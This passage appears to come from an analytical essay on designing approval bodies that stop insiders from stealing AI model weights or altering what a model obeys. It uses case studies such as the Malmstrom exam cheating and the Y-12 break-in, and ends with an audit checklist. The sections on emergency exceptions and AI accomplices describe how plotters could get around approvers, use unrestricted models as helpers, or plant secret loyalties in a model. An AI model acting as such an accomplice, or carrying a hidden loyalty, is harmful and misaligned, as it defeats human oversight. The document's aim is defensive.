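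Harsher penalties also fail to deter approvers who act out of fear. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers were needed to open the vault. The thieves went to the managers' homes dressed as policemen and held their families hostage until both men cooperated. A heavier sentence for dishonest managers would not have prevented the theft. Prosecutors later charged one of the two as a willing participant, and a court acquitted him, so a coerced approver also has reason to fear the investigation.

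Delay and distance protect coerced approvers better than threats of punishment do. If approvers live in different cities and learn only at the last moment who is on a panel, a kidnapper cannot know which families to seize. A week's wait after the vote would force captors to hold their hostages for longer, giving colleagues time to notice that something was wrong. Each approver also needs a way to signal duress while appearing to consent. Approvers should have a written promise that nobody will punish them for consenting under threat if they raise the alarm as soon as it is safe.

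### The missile officers at Malmstrom

Rule-breaking can also spread without any plot, until the people who should report it regard it as normal. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana is responsible for 150 nuclear missiles, and its launch officers took three tests a month. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders sometimes used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100. In January 2014 the Air Force revealed that many of the officers had been sharing the answers.

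The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gives the results of the investigation. Four officers at the centre of the ring, known as "librarians" according to PBS, sent out answers by text message. The messages went back to November 2011, and one included a photograph of a classified answer. The inquiry reviewed 88 cases and confirmed that in 79 of them officers had cheated or had known of the cheating and said nothing. The base had about 200 missile officers.

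Investigators found the ring by accident while searching officers' phones for evidence of drug offences. Officials then questioned the whole missile crew force, and 17 more officers admitted they had known of the shared material. None had reported it, according to Edwards AFB News. The Secretary of the Air Force, Deborah Lee James, said that if one person had spoken up, "this could have been very different."

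These were screened officers in one of the most closely supervised jobs in the world, and their silence suggests that the 0.4 chance of reporting in the worked example may be too high. If each of the 79 had independently had even a 4 percent chance of reporting, there would have been a 96 percent chance of at least one report. If each of ten conspirators in the full design had that 4 percent chance of reporting, they would succeed 7 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, and the penalty needed would be $74 million.

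The comparison is harsh, because sharing exam answers seems trivial next to stealing a powerful model, and these officers could expect no reward for reporting their friends. The officers' decisions were also far from independent. But small breaches are the most likely way for approvers to learn that nobody reports anything.

The evidence in the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* suggests that the cheating came from an older and wider problem rather than one that four junior officers created. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed at least to some extent that squadron leaders knew of improper behaviour, although that is a broad phrase. The investigators also found signs that instructors at the training base had taught students to expect help on tests. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the inquiry, gave a different account,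 telling reporters that the cheating would probably never have happened without the officers at its centre.

More inspection would probably have made matters worse. The inquiry concluded that constant oversight and testing had alienated the crews, and that fear of failure kept officers from admitting weaknesses. The Air Force replaced the scores with pass-or-fail grades and planned to judge crews more by their work in the field. Nine leaders lost their posts and the base's commander resigned, although the inquiry found that none of them had taken part in the cheating.

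An approval body can copy the useful part of this response. It should let approvers admit small breaches, such as consenting to a request without reading it, with little penalty. It should also remove pointless rules, because people who break one every day get used to breaking rules. Bunn and Sagan quote one security specialist's estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful. If overseers find that several approvers knew of a breach and kept quiet, they should treat the silence as more serious than the breach.

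### Emergency exceptions

An insider can wait for a well-known exception to a security measure and exploit it. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving a vault of weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation detectors, an American one and a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays a neighbouring building released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so the staff switched it off, and any of them planning a theft would have known to do it then.

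Suppose an approval body suspends the random draw and the review during emergencies and lets three of five duty officers release the weights. A plotter who can wait for an emergency, or declare one, then faces the same fixed panel as at the start of the example. The chance of success rises from 0.001 back to 0.36, however rarely emergencies occur. Requiring all five officers to consent lowers it only to 0.13, with a penalty of $149 million.

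Unanimity is therefore a poor substitute for the wait, and no emergency procedure should permit the release of weights or a change in what a model obeys. Emergency powers should expire within hours. If an emergency lasts for weeks, the body has time to draw a panel in the normal way. Someone outside the developer should count the emergencies, since a sudden rise may mean managers have found a way around the rules.

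### AI accomplices and routes around the approvers

The worked example counts only approvers, but a plot today would probably need other people too. Suppose it needs four helpers, such as engineers and network administrators, each with a 0.4 chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.13, which would cut the plot's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.00013. If the leader gives the helpers' work to AI systems, that risk of being reported disappears and the chance of success returns to 0.001.

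Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone evade security or plant a secret loyalty in another model. This would restore some of the protection that came from needing human helpers, who could refuse. But a leader could get around these refusals by using a model without such restrictions, so the approvers' control over removing safeguards becomes more important as AI takes over more jobs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes the methods for finding secret loyalties as significantly underdeveloped, so a model's apparent honesty is weak evidence that it has no secret loyalty.

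For the most serious acts, the best safeguard is to keep some steps that only people can perform. For example, someone on staff at the receiving site could confirm a transfer in person, and an employee of another organisation could connect the equipment. Each step adds a person who might report wrongdoing. Approvers should also not all rely on the same AI model to summarise a request, because anyone who controlled that model could mislead the whole panel.

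A plotter may also bypass the approvers, as the contractors did when they reached one of Anthropic's models through a flaw in its access controls. If such a route gives a plot a 5 percent chance of success, the penalty has to be $53 million to deter it, no matter how well the approval body works. Adding approvers would then waste money.

People tend to trust barriers that they have never seen anyone attack. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of seal, the devices that show whether someone has opened a container. The researchers defeated all 120 with materials from a hardware store, in about five minutes on average, without detection under the inspection procedures in use. For AI, the remedy is to list every known way of reaching the weights and pay skilled outsiders to look for others.

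### What the measures cost

The measures take fairly little labour. If a body handles 200 grave requests a year, and each request takes two hours from each of five approvers and four hours from each of two reviewers, the total is 3,600 hours, or about two full-time employees. Delay is a greater burden, because a week's wait for every transfer of weights could leave a whole team idle, and a developer that fears losing ground to a competitor will press for exceptions. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by filing requests for routine transfers well in advance.

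False alarms weaken the safeguards because people may stop taking alarms seriously. If reviewers wrongly stop 5 percent of 200 honest requests a year, they make ten false stops a year. If a real plot occurs once in a thousand years, that is 10,000 false stops for every real plot. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut their way to a building full of weapons-grade uranium at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, setting off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, and the guards had stopped looking. An approval body should measure how quickly its staff respond to alarms, and fix whatever causes the false ones before adding more alarms.

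The harm from suspicion is harder to estimate. Approvers who receive fake bribes from colleagues may stop confiding in one another, which hinders plotters but also makes it harder for an honest approver to ask a friend whether a request looks odd. Resentment can also create the threat that overseers fear. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a demotion or a dispute.

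In the same study, 97 percent of the saboteurs had already worried a supervisor or coworker. The study looked only at people who became saboteurs, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees behave the same way, and it supports watching approvers closely less strongly than it seems to. Close surveillance also produces a file on each approver's debts, health and private life, and a plotter who obtained the files would know whom to bribe or threaten. The overseers should collect little information, delete it on a schedule and keep it away from anyone who can appoint or dismiss approvers.

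### A checklist for an outside assessor

No standard test of an approval body exists yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society. The group ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the most important tasks in AI security, and specifications for expert mock attacks second among the most cost-effective. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such services. An assessor could start from the table.

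| Part of the design | Drill | Sign of failure | Evidence to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Trace who can hire, pay or dismiss each approver | One person has influence over many seats | Appointment letters, pay records, disclosures of other income |
| Random draw | File decoy requests and follow them through | The same people meet too often, or requests vanish after a draw | Every draw, including cancelled ones |
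| Log | Pick entries at random and ask for the originals | Missing originals, or acts with no entry | Roots signed by outside witnesses, records from the machine itself |
| Review | Plant corrupt requests by an unfamiliar team | Reviewers catch only the usual team's requests | Raw results, including every miss |
| Reporting | Plant offers, and send a test report on a holiday | Years without a report, or a slow freeze | Times of each report, reply and freeze |
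| Immunity and rewards | Ask for immunity as a test informant | A leader can see the request or withdraw the money | Written terms, and a balance confirmed by the trustees |
| Exceptions | Stage a mock emergency | Waivers become more frequent or have no end date | A list of all waivers and who granted them |
| Other routes | Hire outsiders to reach decoy weights without approval | Old weaknesses remain open | The attackers' own report, unedited |

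The people being tested must not learn about a drill in advance. At Y-12, years before the break-in, the security contractor told its guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers to expect. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that recorded when they were shot. The contractor received "outstanding" ratings and $2.2 million in bonuses. Bunn recommended that teams independent of the guards design such exercises, and Banerjee and Aarne want the intelligence agencies to supply mock attackers for AI companies. An assessor should choose the date and bring the attackers, and no bonus should depend on the score.

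Asking people whether they have colluded cannot replace a drill. After the cheating at Malmstrom, the Air Force asked every missile officer at its other two missile bases about cheating and found none. It did not search phones there, and reporters at the briefing doubted the result. An assessor should be equally wary when mock attackers find nothing, because they may only have lacked time or imagination.

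The chance that an approver will report an offer to collude is the hardest number to establish. If approvers report 20 of 50 planted offers, the true rate probably lies between 26 and 54 percent. If each member of a pool of twenty approvers received one planted offer every five years, the pool would take more than twelve years to produce 50 offers. Twenty such pools that shared their results could produce 50 in about eight months. The assessor should count offers from friends or superiors separately from offers from strangers.

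No drill can measure how many approvers would obey the same leader in a crisis, so the assessor can ask the developer to name the smallest group that could release the weights without anyone else being able to stop them. The assessor can then try to find a smaller one. If the smallest group found is one person, the approval body has failed, whatever its other scores.
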